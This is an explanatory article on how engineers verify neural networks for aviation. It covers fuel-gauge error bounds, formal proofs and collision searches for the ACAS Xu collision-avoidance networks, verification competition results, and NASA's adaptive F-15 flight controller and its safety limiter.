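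The probabilities also depend on drawing the test points from the distribution of conditions that aircraft meet. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, object that the safety claim fails if that distribution is even slightly wrong. Zakrzewski had already seen the problem and argued that every statistical reliability calculation in certification makes assumptions of this kind. That is partly fair, but a pump's failure rate can come from service records, and records for every combination of tilt, temperature and acceleration would be harder to find. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, discusses only briefly whether certification authorities would accept statistical verification at all.

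### A solver in place of the grid

In 2022, Sidrane and colleagues at Stanford University returned to the fuel gauge with a method that gives a guaranteed bound and can handle several hidden layers. Their network estimates the fuel mass from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. It has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 neurons, and about 3,300 weights and offsets.

They used mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver finds the largest value of some quantity under linear constraints, with some variables allowed to be only 0 or 1. It suits networks whose neurons output their input $s$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. If $s$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, four constraints describe the neuron's output $t$ exactly:

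$$t \ge 0, \quad t \ge s, \quad t \le uz, \quad t \le s - l(1-z)$$

Setting $z = 1$ forces $t = s$, and setting $z = 0$ forces $t = 0$. The tank model contains sines, products and other nonlinear terms, which the researchers enclosed between straight-line segments above and below. The solver then searches for the state and the noise that maximize the gauge's error. Because the segments enclose the true values, the solver can overestimate the worst-case error but never underestimate it. Other researchers have used related solvers to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks.

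The run took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores and found a worst-case error of about 15%, with most of the operating range between 5% and 10%. Those errors are large for a fuel gauge, and the researchers suggest that the network may need retraining. They also tested 63,000 random samples for each band of fuel mass and found errors much smaller than the proved bound. But when they fed the solver's worst cases into the original tank model, without the straight-line approximation, the errors were close to the bound, which showed that random testing had missed large errors that were real.

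The guarantee covers noise of up to three standard deviations on each of the twelve sensors, which is 96.8% of the noise distribution. The proof gives no limit on the error for the remaining readings, about one set in 31, and that gap matters in aviation. If the noise is normally distributed, the researchers would have had to allow about 6.5 standard deviations per sensor to leave out only one set in a billion, and the bound would have been larger. They also still needed a grid, because they had no formula for the height of the fuel at each sensor. They used tables calculated from a design model of the tank instead, which split the problem into 7,488 cells. They don't expect the method to scale to the largest networks, with a million parameters or more.

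### A trusted table and an accurate tank

Both kinds of proof compare the network with a reference and are only as good as that reference. When a network replaces a table, Zakrzewski assumes that the table has already been validated and that its values are true. Using the network instead of the table saves memory, but this is a modest benefit. The case for a network is stronger with noisy sensors, because the network learns to combine their readings and the reference can be a simulation that is too large or too slow for the aircraft and runs only on the ground.

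The simulation must then match the real tank, which is a demanding condition because the same simulation usually produces the training data. If the simulation leaves out the bending of the wing, the network learns to model a rigid tank, and the check finds no error because it compares the network with that same rigid tank. Zakrzewski accepts that the simulation and the physical sensors may need certifying along with the network. He also suggests treating inaccuracies in the simulated readings as additional noise, which is sound if their size is known but loosens the bound.

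The Stanford proof shows how easily such assumptions enter. Its tank model fixes the wing halfway between its unloaded and fully loaded shapes and the total acceleration at 10 metres per second squared. The proof is valid for those values, but an aircraft's wing shape and acceleration change in turbulence. The researchers acknowledge that letting more of the model's constants vary would slow the calculation.

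### No record of a certified gauge

No known public record shows a regulator certifying a fuel gauge that relies on a neural network. The closest evidence is a 2002 remark by Hull and colleagues that a software tool based on their methods was "in the process of being qualified by the FAA". Qualification would have let developers rely on the tool's results in place of some other checks, but it would not have approved any network. No known record shows that the FAA completed the qualification.

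Later sources are consistent with this. Wilkinson and colleagues, who found no adaptive systems in civil aviation, present the Goodrich gauge as research. Simmonds was still developing the idea in 2017, when it applied for the patent *Fuel Gauging System and Improved Methodology for Fuel Quantity Estimation* (Quartarone, Zakrzewski and Foley, 2019). The patented system divides the range of tilt among several smaller networks and can blend their outputs where two ranges overlap. The inventors claim better accuracy, possibly with fewer or cheaper sensors, but they don't claim certification. *The Future of Avionics*, an undated trade article from Mobility Engineering, reports that regulators have yet to certify any application of machine learning.

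The public paperwork for an approved gauge doesn't have to mention the algorithm inside, so an unpublicised approval is possible. It seems unlikely, though, because Redman and colleagues list Zakrzewski as a member of their 2020 project, which still treated machine learning in commercial aviation as a future development.

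## Proving properties of a network: aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers can check a fuel gauge by comparing the number it outputs with the right one. For a collision-avoidance system, which outputs advice such as "turn left", they want to prove other properties, for example that it never advises an aircraft to fly straight on towards another one. Since 2017, researchers have proved many such properties for a set of networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

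### Forty-five networks for one table

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a family of systems designed to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, computed the best action in each situation, and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as over two gigabytes, and Pagetti (2023) gives it as four. Either is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers at Stanford trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes.

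The system works from seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers picked nine values of that time, combined them with the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, with about 13,000 weights and offsets in total. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

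Five inputs would be few enough for a grid of test points like the fuel gauge's. Covering the gaps between those points relies on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change as the inputs change. A simple bound for a deep network multiplies the layers' bounds together and is usually far too large to be useful. Before 2017, the main evidence for the design was 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out bad advice in situations between the simulated ones.

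### Asserting the opposite

A property consists of a range for each input and a condition that the outputs must meet for all inputs within those ranges. The engineer asks a solver to find an input within the ranges that breaks the condition. If the solver finds one, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

As in the Stanford fuel gauge, each neuron outputs either its input or zero, so it follows one of two straight lines. Once the solver has chosen a line for every neuron, the whole network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, quickly determines whether the property holds. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of lines, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every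 network.

They illustrate their own method on a network with two hidden neurons:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ stays below 1.1 for every $x$ from −1 to 1. The solver looks for an $x$ in that range with $y \ge 1.1$. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so on this information alone $y$ could be as high as 2, and the solver has to split the problem on the first neuron:

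- If the first neuron is on, $x$ is at least 0. The second neuron's input, $-x$, is then at most 0, so its output is 0. That leaves $y = x$, which is at most 1.
- If the first neuron is off, $x$ is at most 0 and only the second neuron contributes. That leaves $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows 1.1, so the property is proved. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but the solver needed only two cases because fixing one neuron also fixed the other. The same happens on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest.

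Now take a false property, that $y$ stays below 0.5 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The solver, Reluplex, starts with every quantity at zero and repairs one violation at a time. A counterexample needs a $y$ of at least 0.5, so Reluplex sets $y$ to 0.5. The sum then requires the first neuron to output 0.5, although that neuron's input is still 0. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which makes $x = 0.5$. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0. Everything is now consistent, so $x = 0.5$ is a counterexample, found without splitting. The main idea in Reluplex is to let a neuron's output temporarily mismatch its input, and to split only on neurons that repeatedly need repair.

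Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three, and four general logic solvers each solved two or none.

### Ten properties

The team then checked ten properties of the collision-avoidance system. The table lists seven of them, with the total computing time over all the networks tested.

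| Property | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Both proved on 42 | 11 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on the one network tested | 5 |
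| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample | 11 |

Reluplex also proved the other three, each on a single network, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had also suggested, and the team planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

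### A collision that the proofs allowed

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by a single network. Property 3 guarantees that the system orders a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. Whether the turn avoids the intruder depends on the speeds of both aircraft and on the system's advice over the following seconds. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

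Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. Once a second, the system gives advice based on the current situation, the aircraft turns accordingly, and its new position affects the next advice. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Every encounter started beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). They counted a collision when the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

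They worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. They repeated this step until either no earlier positions were possible, which ruled out the collisions in that group, or they reached a starting point beyond the system's range, which gave a complete path to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. They then replayed the resulting paths without rounding to check that the collisions were real.

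The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. That looks more like a limit of the system's range than a fault in the networks. In a more worrying case, the intruder comes up from behind. The aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back and causes the collision. In another case, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's input range.

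Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the original evaluation. Batches averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically. Even 150 million simulations of each kind produced no collisions at the more extreme speeds that the backward search had found.

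A proof that took 32 minutes established that there are no collisions when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so the version installed on the aircraft would have to include the rounding step. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, there were collisions again.

None of this contradicts the earlier proofs. Property 3 still holds for the 42 networks, but nobody had shown that properties like it are together enough to prevent collisions. Requiring that the aircraft never collide would be too strict, because no system can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one that is chasing it. A usable requirement has to limit what the intruder may do, and setting those limits takes knowledge of air traffic that a solver can't provide. Bak and Tran also didn't run their search on the original table, so it isn't clear how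 many of the collisions come from compressing it into networks.

### Keeping part of the table

If engineers trust the table, they can avoid much of this by requiring the networks to give the same advice as it does. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid design to make this kind of compression certifiable. According to Pagetti, a conventional safety net takes over where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

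The aircraft can't compare the networks with the table in flight, since it would need to carry the whole table, so engineers have to find the disagreements beforehand. One way is to divide the input range into boxes and use a solver to try to prove, for each box, that the network gives the same advice as the table. The aircraft then carries the networks plus the table entries for the boxes where the proof failed. If those boxes covered a twentieth of a two-gigabyte table, their entries would take up about 100 megabytes, which is over thirty times the size of the networks but still much smaller than the full table.

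In this design the solver has a well-defined property to prove. As with the fuel gauge, however, the proof is only as good as the table, so engineers still have to validate the table in realistic encounters. For ACAS Xa, the version for manned aircraft, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* uses simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours and compares the results with those of TCAS.

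### What solvers can handle in 2026

Newer solvers split less because they start with better bounds. In the two-neuron example, each neuron's input $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and over that range $\max(0, s)$ is never above the straight line $(s+1)/2$. Using this line for both neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

which proves the property without any splitting. The leading tools carry bounds like this through every layer on graphics processors, and split only where the result is too loose.

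*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for thirteen tools run on hardware of equal cost. Checking the ten ACAS Xu properties took 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The 186 include property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle. PyRAT proved property 1 in under three seconds for each of the 45 networks, not counting start-up, whereas Reluplex had averaged about 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the property. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

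| Networks | Weights and offsets | Inputs | What the tools had to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties | 186 of 186 settled |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | Steering stays close to a simpler model's | 60 of 60 settled |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 18 of 18 proved |
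| Traffic-sign readers with one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | The same | None proved, 36 counterexamples in 45 queries |

The size of the network is no longer the main obstacle to a proof. How the network is built and how much its input may vary matter more. Each proof for VGG-16 covers one photograph and slight changes to its pixels, sometimes to a single pixel. It establishes that these changes don't alter the network's answer, but not that the network will be right about the next photograph.

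The taxiing controller also works from camera images, yet its proofs cover a range of situations. Its developers fed it images from a second network, which generates them from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so a solver can check ranges of their values. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, which is the same kind of weakness as relying on a simulated fuel tank.

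Some of the 2026 problems also include the physics that the ten ACAS Xu properties left out. In one set, a small network models the motion of a quadrotor drone, and the tools had to prove that the drone's controller is stable. Two tools settled all 80 queries. There are only a few of these systems, each with at most six inputs, but the proofs cover what the vehicle does rather than a single decision.

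### Errors in the solvers

A regulator who relies on such a proof also relies on the solver. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer. Vibecheck came second with none, although its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it in two months.

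A tool can also score well despite making errors. In one set of problems, tools had to determine whether tiny pixel changes could alter the answers of two small vision transformers. A tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the people who set the problems had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but this result doesn't show that it does.

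A better safeguard is to make the solver write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds this feature to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of 180 queries on 45 networks. Some of the proofs were incorrect, although the answers were right. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to make written proofs compulsory in the competition.

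A correct proof usually describes exact arithmetic, while the computer on the aircraft rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues find that rounding can change the verdict when an output is very close to the limit. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property with some margin.

### What credit regulators have offered

For ordinary airborne software, DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods (mathematical proof techniques), allows proofs to meet some certification objectives. Collins Aerospace (2019) expects these proofs to replace some, but not all, testing.

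For networks, EASA's most direct statement is an April 2023 report it wrote with Collins, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. The two organisations looked at how formal methods could support learning assurance, a development process that sets requirements for the data, the training and the trained model as well as the code. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance staff on the ground. They used formal methods and statistics to check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended.

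Collins has also entered three networks for this kind of task in the competition, with examples of such properties. Some limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 of the sensor readings vary by up to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings change, or to stay within a given range when the inputs do. Seven tools settled all 62 queries in 2026, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Most of these properties apply only around individual points in the test data, so even a full set of proofs would leave most of the input range unchecked.

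In its account of the project, Collins Aerospace presents formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of EASA's key objectives. EASA is more cautious in its summary. It agrees that formal methods can help assess a network against those objectives, but it recommends no method or tool and says the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. MLEAP, a larger EASA research project on approving machine learning, used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. In describing that work, EASA calls formal methods an efficient way to meet the objectives and says the project's findings will support its rulemaking on AI.

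EASA has indicated that a proof could count as evidence towards some objectives, as part of a larger argument. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* sketches such an argument for ACAS Xu, based on the draft standard from the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee. The bearing-life report and MLEAP are research, and neither approves a product. No known public record shows that a regulator has approved the ACAS Xu networks, or any other network, on the basis of a formal proof.

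## Networks that keep learning in flight: NASA's F-15 programme

The proofs for fuel gauges and collision-avoidance networks require the weights to stay fixed after engineers check them. But a fixed network can't be relied on to cope with damage unlike anything in its training data. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried to build a controller that could learn, within seconds, to fly an aircraft with unforeseen damage. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without a matching transfer of fuel. The mismatch made the aircraft less stable than its control system could handle.

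Engineers had worked on adaptive autopilots since the early 1950s, but research declined after an X-15 rocket plane crashed (Burken and Larson, 2009, *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*). NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California flew the new controllers on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The aircraft had canards (small extra wings ahead of the main ones), a digital flight control system with four redundant channels, and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces.

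### A pre-trained network in 1999

The first network to fly was fixed. It stored the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, numbers from wind-tunnel tests that describe how strongly the aircraft reacts to changes in its motion or its control surfaces. Broderick (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, wrote a verification plan for a design with two inputs (altitude and Mach number), 20 hidden neurons and 32 outputs, one for each derivative. Broderick considered white-box testing, which examines the internal workings of code, not applicable to a network. The plan relied on comparing outputs with known answers, and set aside a fifth of the data to do so.

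NASA and Boeing flew the network in stages, according to NASA's magazine Tech Briefs. At first it ran on live flight data, but its outputs went only to the recording instruments. Later it supplied the derivatives to a controller, which used them to calculate its gains (the factors that turn errors into commands). The flights covered both subsonic and supersonic conditions and ended in April 1999. The problem was much the same as with the fuel gauge, since a network replaced a table, but here a pilot could quickly switch the network off.

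### A controller that learns

The adaptive networks flew from early 2006. The controller around them worked in four steps:

1. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the response a well-behaved aircraft would give, such as a certain pitch rate.
2. The computer works out which control-surface positions should produce that response. It uses a simple model of the aircraft, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the aircraft's motion and $u$ the surface positions, and solves it for $u$.
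3. A conventional feedback controller compares the actual response with the desired one and adds a correction.
4. The network adds a further correction, for errors too large or too persistent for the conventional controller.

The network had only seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw, with no hidden layer and no S-shaped activation function. Its output was a weighted sum of its inputs, $U_{ad} = W^T B_a$, where $B_a$ is the list of inputs and $W$ the weights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, point out that changing these weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's gains. An engineer could say what each weight did, which is impossible for most networks, so the F-15 was in some ways an easy case.

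Eighty times a second, the computer updated the weights by this law:

$$\dot{W} = -G\,(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

$Z$ is a learning signal calculated from the difference between the desired and actual response. The first term changes a weight whenever its input and an error occur together. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and the term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The engineers also capped the weights and added dead zones, so the network ignored errors below a threshold. They set each threshold at 120% of the errors they saw in simulation with a healthy aircraft.

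### What the stability proof guarantees

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Such a proof involves finding an energy-like quantity and showing that it cannot keep growing.

A version with one weight shows how this works. Suppose damage adds an unwanted acceleration $\theta b$, where $b$ is a measured input and $\theta$ is unknown, and the network removes $Wb$ of it. Let $e$ be the desired rate minus the actual rate, and let the conventional controller shrink the error at a rate $k$. Leaving out the $L$ term, we have

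$$\dot{e} = -ke - (\theta - W)\,b, \qquad \dot{W} = -G\,e\,b$$

Take as the energy

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \frac{(\theta - W)^2}{2G}$$

When we differentiate $V$, the terms containing $b$ cancel and leave $\dot{V} = -ke^2$, which is never positive, so $V$ never rises above its starting value. If the error and the weight both start at zero, the error never exceeds $|\theta|/\sqrt{G}$ and the weight stays between 0 and $2\theta$.

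This bound is of little use to a certifier because it depends on $\theta$, the severity of damage that nobody has seen yet. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, say that the theory gives neither the size of the final bounds nor the time it takes to reach them. The proof also doesn't show that $W$ reaches the correct value, $\theta$. If the pilot flies gently and $b$ stays near zero, $W$ barely changes, so it can stay wrong without $V$ rising.

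The proof also assumes that the equations describe the whole aircraft. A steady gust adds a term that can make $V$ rise, and Nguyen shows that the weights can then grow without limit even though the gust is bounded. The $L$ term prevents this. In the one-weight version, once $|W|$ exceeds $|b|/L$, the pull towards zero is stronger than the learning. The $L$ term also makes the aircraft follow commands less exactly.

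Delay is harder to deal with. A larger $G$ tightens the theoretical bound, but Nguyen shows that it also reduces the delay the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Signals between the F-15's network and its flight computers took four or five computing cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds. Flight-control engineers normally work with stability margins, which measure how close a system is to instability, but standard Lyapunov theory doesn't provide them. Burken and Larson report that the project tried to use Lyapunov methods for its own verification and that the attempt "was not conclusive".

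### Tests on the ground

With no conclusive proof, the project relied heavily on simulation. In St. Louis, Boeing connected real flight computers to a simulated aircraft, and pilots flew it with injected failures. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilots found several places where the cockpit controls didn't match the specification, and that the project accepted these mismatches. The pilots could choose among about 450 combinations of settings, so the team tested only a small subset.

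For a later version of the network, Larson and colleagues ran the same inputs through the original design model, the C code generated from it, and the flight processor. The aircraft's data bus cut 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, so the results could never match exactly, and the engineers accepted differences within a tolerance. They also scripted a test for each requirement, and a test conductor and a witness both judged whether it passed. The engineers corrected some failures with new settings and flew with the minor ones, using procedures to work around them.

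When the left stabilator (one of the two moving tail surfaces) stuck 4 degrees from its normal position, the right one had to move 3 degrees and each aileron more than 5 degrees to keep the aircraft level. The airframe had not been designed for that combination of loads. The team had a model that predicted 45 component loads, but it was too large for the flight control processor's memory. For the 2006 flights, the team therefore flew only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was within 70% of the design limit.

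These tests could show that the code worked as designed and that the aircraft flew acceptably in the chosen cases. Jacklin and colleagues say that only simulation can really explore whether learning is stable and settles, but that it can never show that there are no errors.

### A running estimate of confidence

NASA's Ames Research Center developed a "confidence tool" to judge the network while it was learning. It treats each weight as uncertain, with a probability distribution that it updates from the data. For a weighted sum, if $\Sigma$ is the matrix of the weights' variances and covariances, the variance of the output is

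$$\mathrm{Var}(U_{ad}) = B_a^T\,\Sigma\,B_a$$

The tool turns this kind of variance into a confidence interval around the network's output. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried it in the F-15 simulator by simulating a canard failure. The interval was narrow before the failure, widened sharply after it, and narrowed again as the pilot moved the stick and the network adapted.

Engineers could use a wide interval as a signal to stop or restart learning. A narrow interval is harder to interpret because it shows only that learning has settled. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't distinguish the best set of weights from a worse set that small changes don't improve.

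### The floating limiter

The network ran on a single research processor with no backup. The four-channel flight computers met Level A, but this processor and its software met only Level B. The worst failure the team considered was a hardover, in which the processor suddenly sends a full command and keeps sending it. The flight computers had to be ready for this at any moment.

The engineers' first defence was to set fixed limits on the aircraft's motion. When they simulated a nose-up hardover, the limit disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the limit never tripped because the lateral acceleration stayed below the threshold. The pilots had asked for disconnections to cause no more than 2 g of vertical and 0.5 g of lateral acceleration beyond steady flight.

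A fixed limit reacts late because it watches the aircraft, which takes time to respond to a command. The team's solution, the floating limiter, watches the command itself:

1. The limiter places a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window drifts slowly to re-centre on the command. A large but slow change, such as rebalancing a damaged aircraft, can therefore get through.
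3. If the command moves in one direction and reaches the edge, the limiter slows it to the drift rate, tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command is still at the edge when the time runs out, the flight computers disconnect the network and fade back to the conventional controller over one second.

For pitch, the timer allowed a tenth of a second, or eight computing cycles. With the floating limiter, the aircraft reached only about 2.3 g in the simulated hardover. Engineers repeated the test at every half-second point in each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case with a canard failure, the aircraft peaked at 11 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. Predicted loads on the forward fuselage fell from over 200% of the design limit to well below 80%, the cutoff for these later tests.

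The limiter that protected the aircraft from the network had to be tight enough to catch a hardover and loose enough to let the network correct a real failure. Engineers gave it one drift rate for normal flight, another for the three seconds after a failure and a third for later. They chose these rates to suit the type and size of failure they were about to simulate. The network needed no advance knowledge of the failure, but engineers needed it to set the limiter, and an airliner's designers would not have it.

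Burken and Larson report that the limiter disconnected the network 14 times. They say the project handled verification by limiting the size of the research computer's commands. The flights' safety therefore depended on the limiter and the conventional controller, and the project didn't have to prove that the network would learn correctly.

### What the flights found

The team first simulated a stuck stabilator. This halves the response to a pitch command and also makes the aircraft roll. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 to 3 is satisfactory, 4 to 6 is acceptable, 7 to 9 is merely controllable and 10 means loss of control. Without a failure, both gave a 2 for holding position precisely. With the failure, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for the same task:

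| Stabilator stuck at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in both |

The pilots were adapting too, which was part of the problem. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the same failure and no network, which left little for the network to improve. The network did help in pitch. In one test, pilot A found the aircraft more responsive, and the measured unwanted roll when the pilot moved the stick forward or back was about 30% lower.

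Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and add to the motion they are meant to stop. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it mainly to one pitch weight, which fed the roll command into the pitch controls but also reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft. Their analysis showed that a larger value of one roll weight would have stopped the oscillation with no apparent drawback. The network never made that change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone. They were small and bounded, as the proof guarantees, even while the pilot was struggling to control the aircraft.

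The network did better when the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards moved. Bosworth found that, at a severe setting, the strength of the pitch control loop could fall by about 18% with the network off, and about 44% with it on, before the aircraft became unstable. At a mild setting, the network made little difference.

The weights didn't settle, however, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the severe setting, the network kept strengthening the loop until one weight hit its cap. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but it had less margin against fast oscillations, and Bosworth warns that the controller could eventually have begun to shake the airframe. The network was reducing the error, as designed, but this also reduced the margin, which the network didn't measure and the error didn't include.

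In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues blame much of the trouble on feeding the network the conventional controller's correction, which came from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction, and the signal delay made this worse. They changed the inputs, simplified the dead zones and added a term that makes the weights decay. In flight, the redesigned network performed significantly better with stuck control surfaces than either the old network or no network.

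### From a research flight to a certificate

NASA had to show that two trained test pilots could safely fly one aircraft through a planned set of tests. It dropped plans to fly supersonic and kept the adaptive flights between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room confirmed each selection. The conventional controller was a good fallback because the aircraft was still flyable with these failures. A passenger aircraft damaged badly enough to need the network might not be flyable without it, so disconnecting the network would not be a safe response to a fault. Certification would also have to cover every aircraft of the type in all weather, with ordinary crews and unplanned damage.

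No adaptive flight controller had been approved for civil use when Jacklin reviewed the subject in 2008, and Nguyen reported the same in January 2018. Konatala, Müller and colleagues wrote in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (June 2024) that the FAA had still certified none. They added that EASA's machine-learning guidance covered systems that assist or work with people, but not more autonomous ones like theirs.

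Konatala and colleagues used a Cessna Citation II to fly an experimental controller that learns in flight. The Citation is a certified small business jet that meets the European rules for large aeroplanes. They listed 15 design requirements for the controller and checked 11. The four they left unchecked covered turbulence, the speed and accuracy of the response, engine failure, and handling qualities. The F-15's pilots had run into trouble with handling, and engine failure is the kind of event adaptive controllers are meant to help with.

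### Why engineers freeze the weights

Jacklin and colleagues say that DO-178B requires software in service to behave as it did in testing. This is hard to show for a network that keeps learning. One reply is that adaptive software is still deterministic, because the same inputs and starting weights always give the same result. Jacklin and colleagues accept this but think it doesn't help much, because a controller may have to restart in mid-flight, in conditions that no test reproduced exactly.

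Learning can also go wrong when everything else is working. Jacklin and colleagues describe algorithms that estimate how an aircraft responds to its controls. If the controller is working well, its commands hardly change, so the algorithm may start fitting sensor noise. Broderick had warned in 1997 that a network that keeps training in operation can become overtrained and brittle, and would need a maintenance programme, as hardware does. Nguyen considers incorrect learning worse than no learning.

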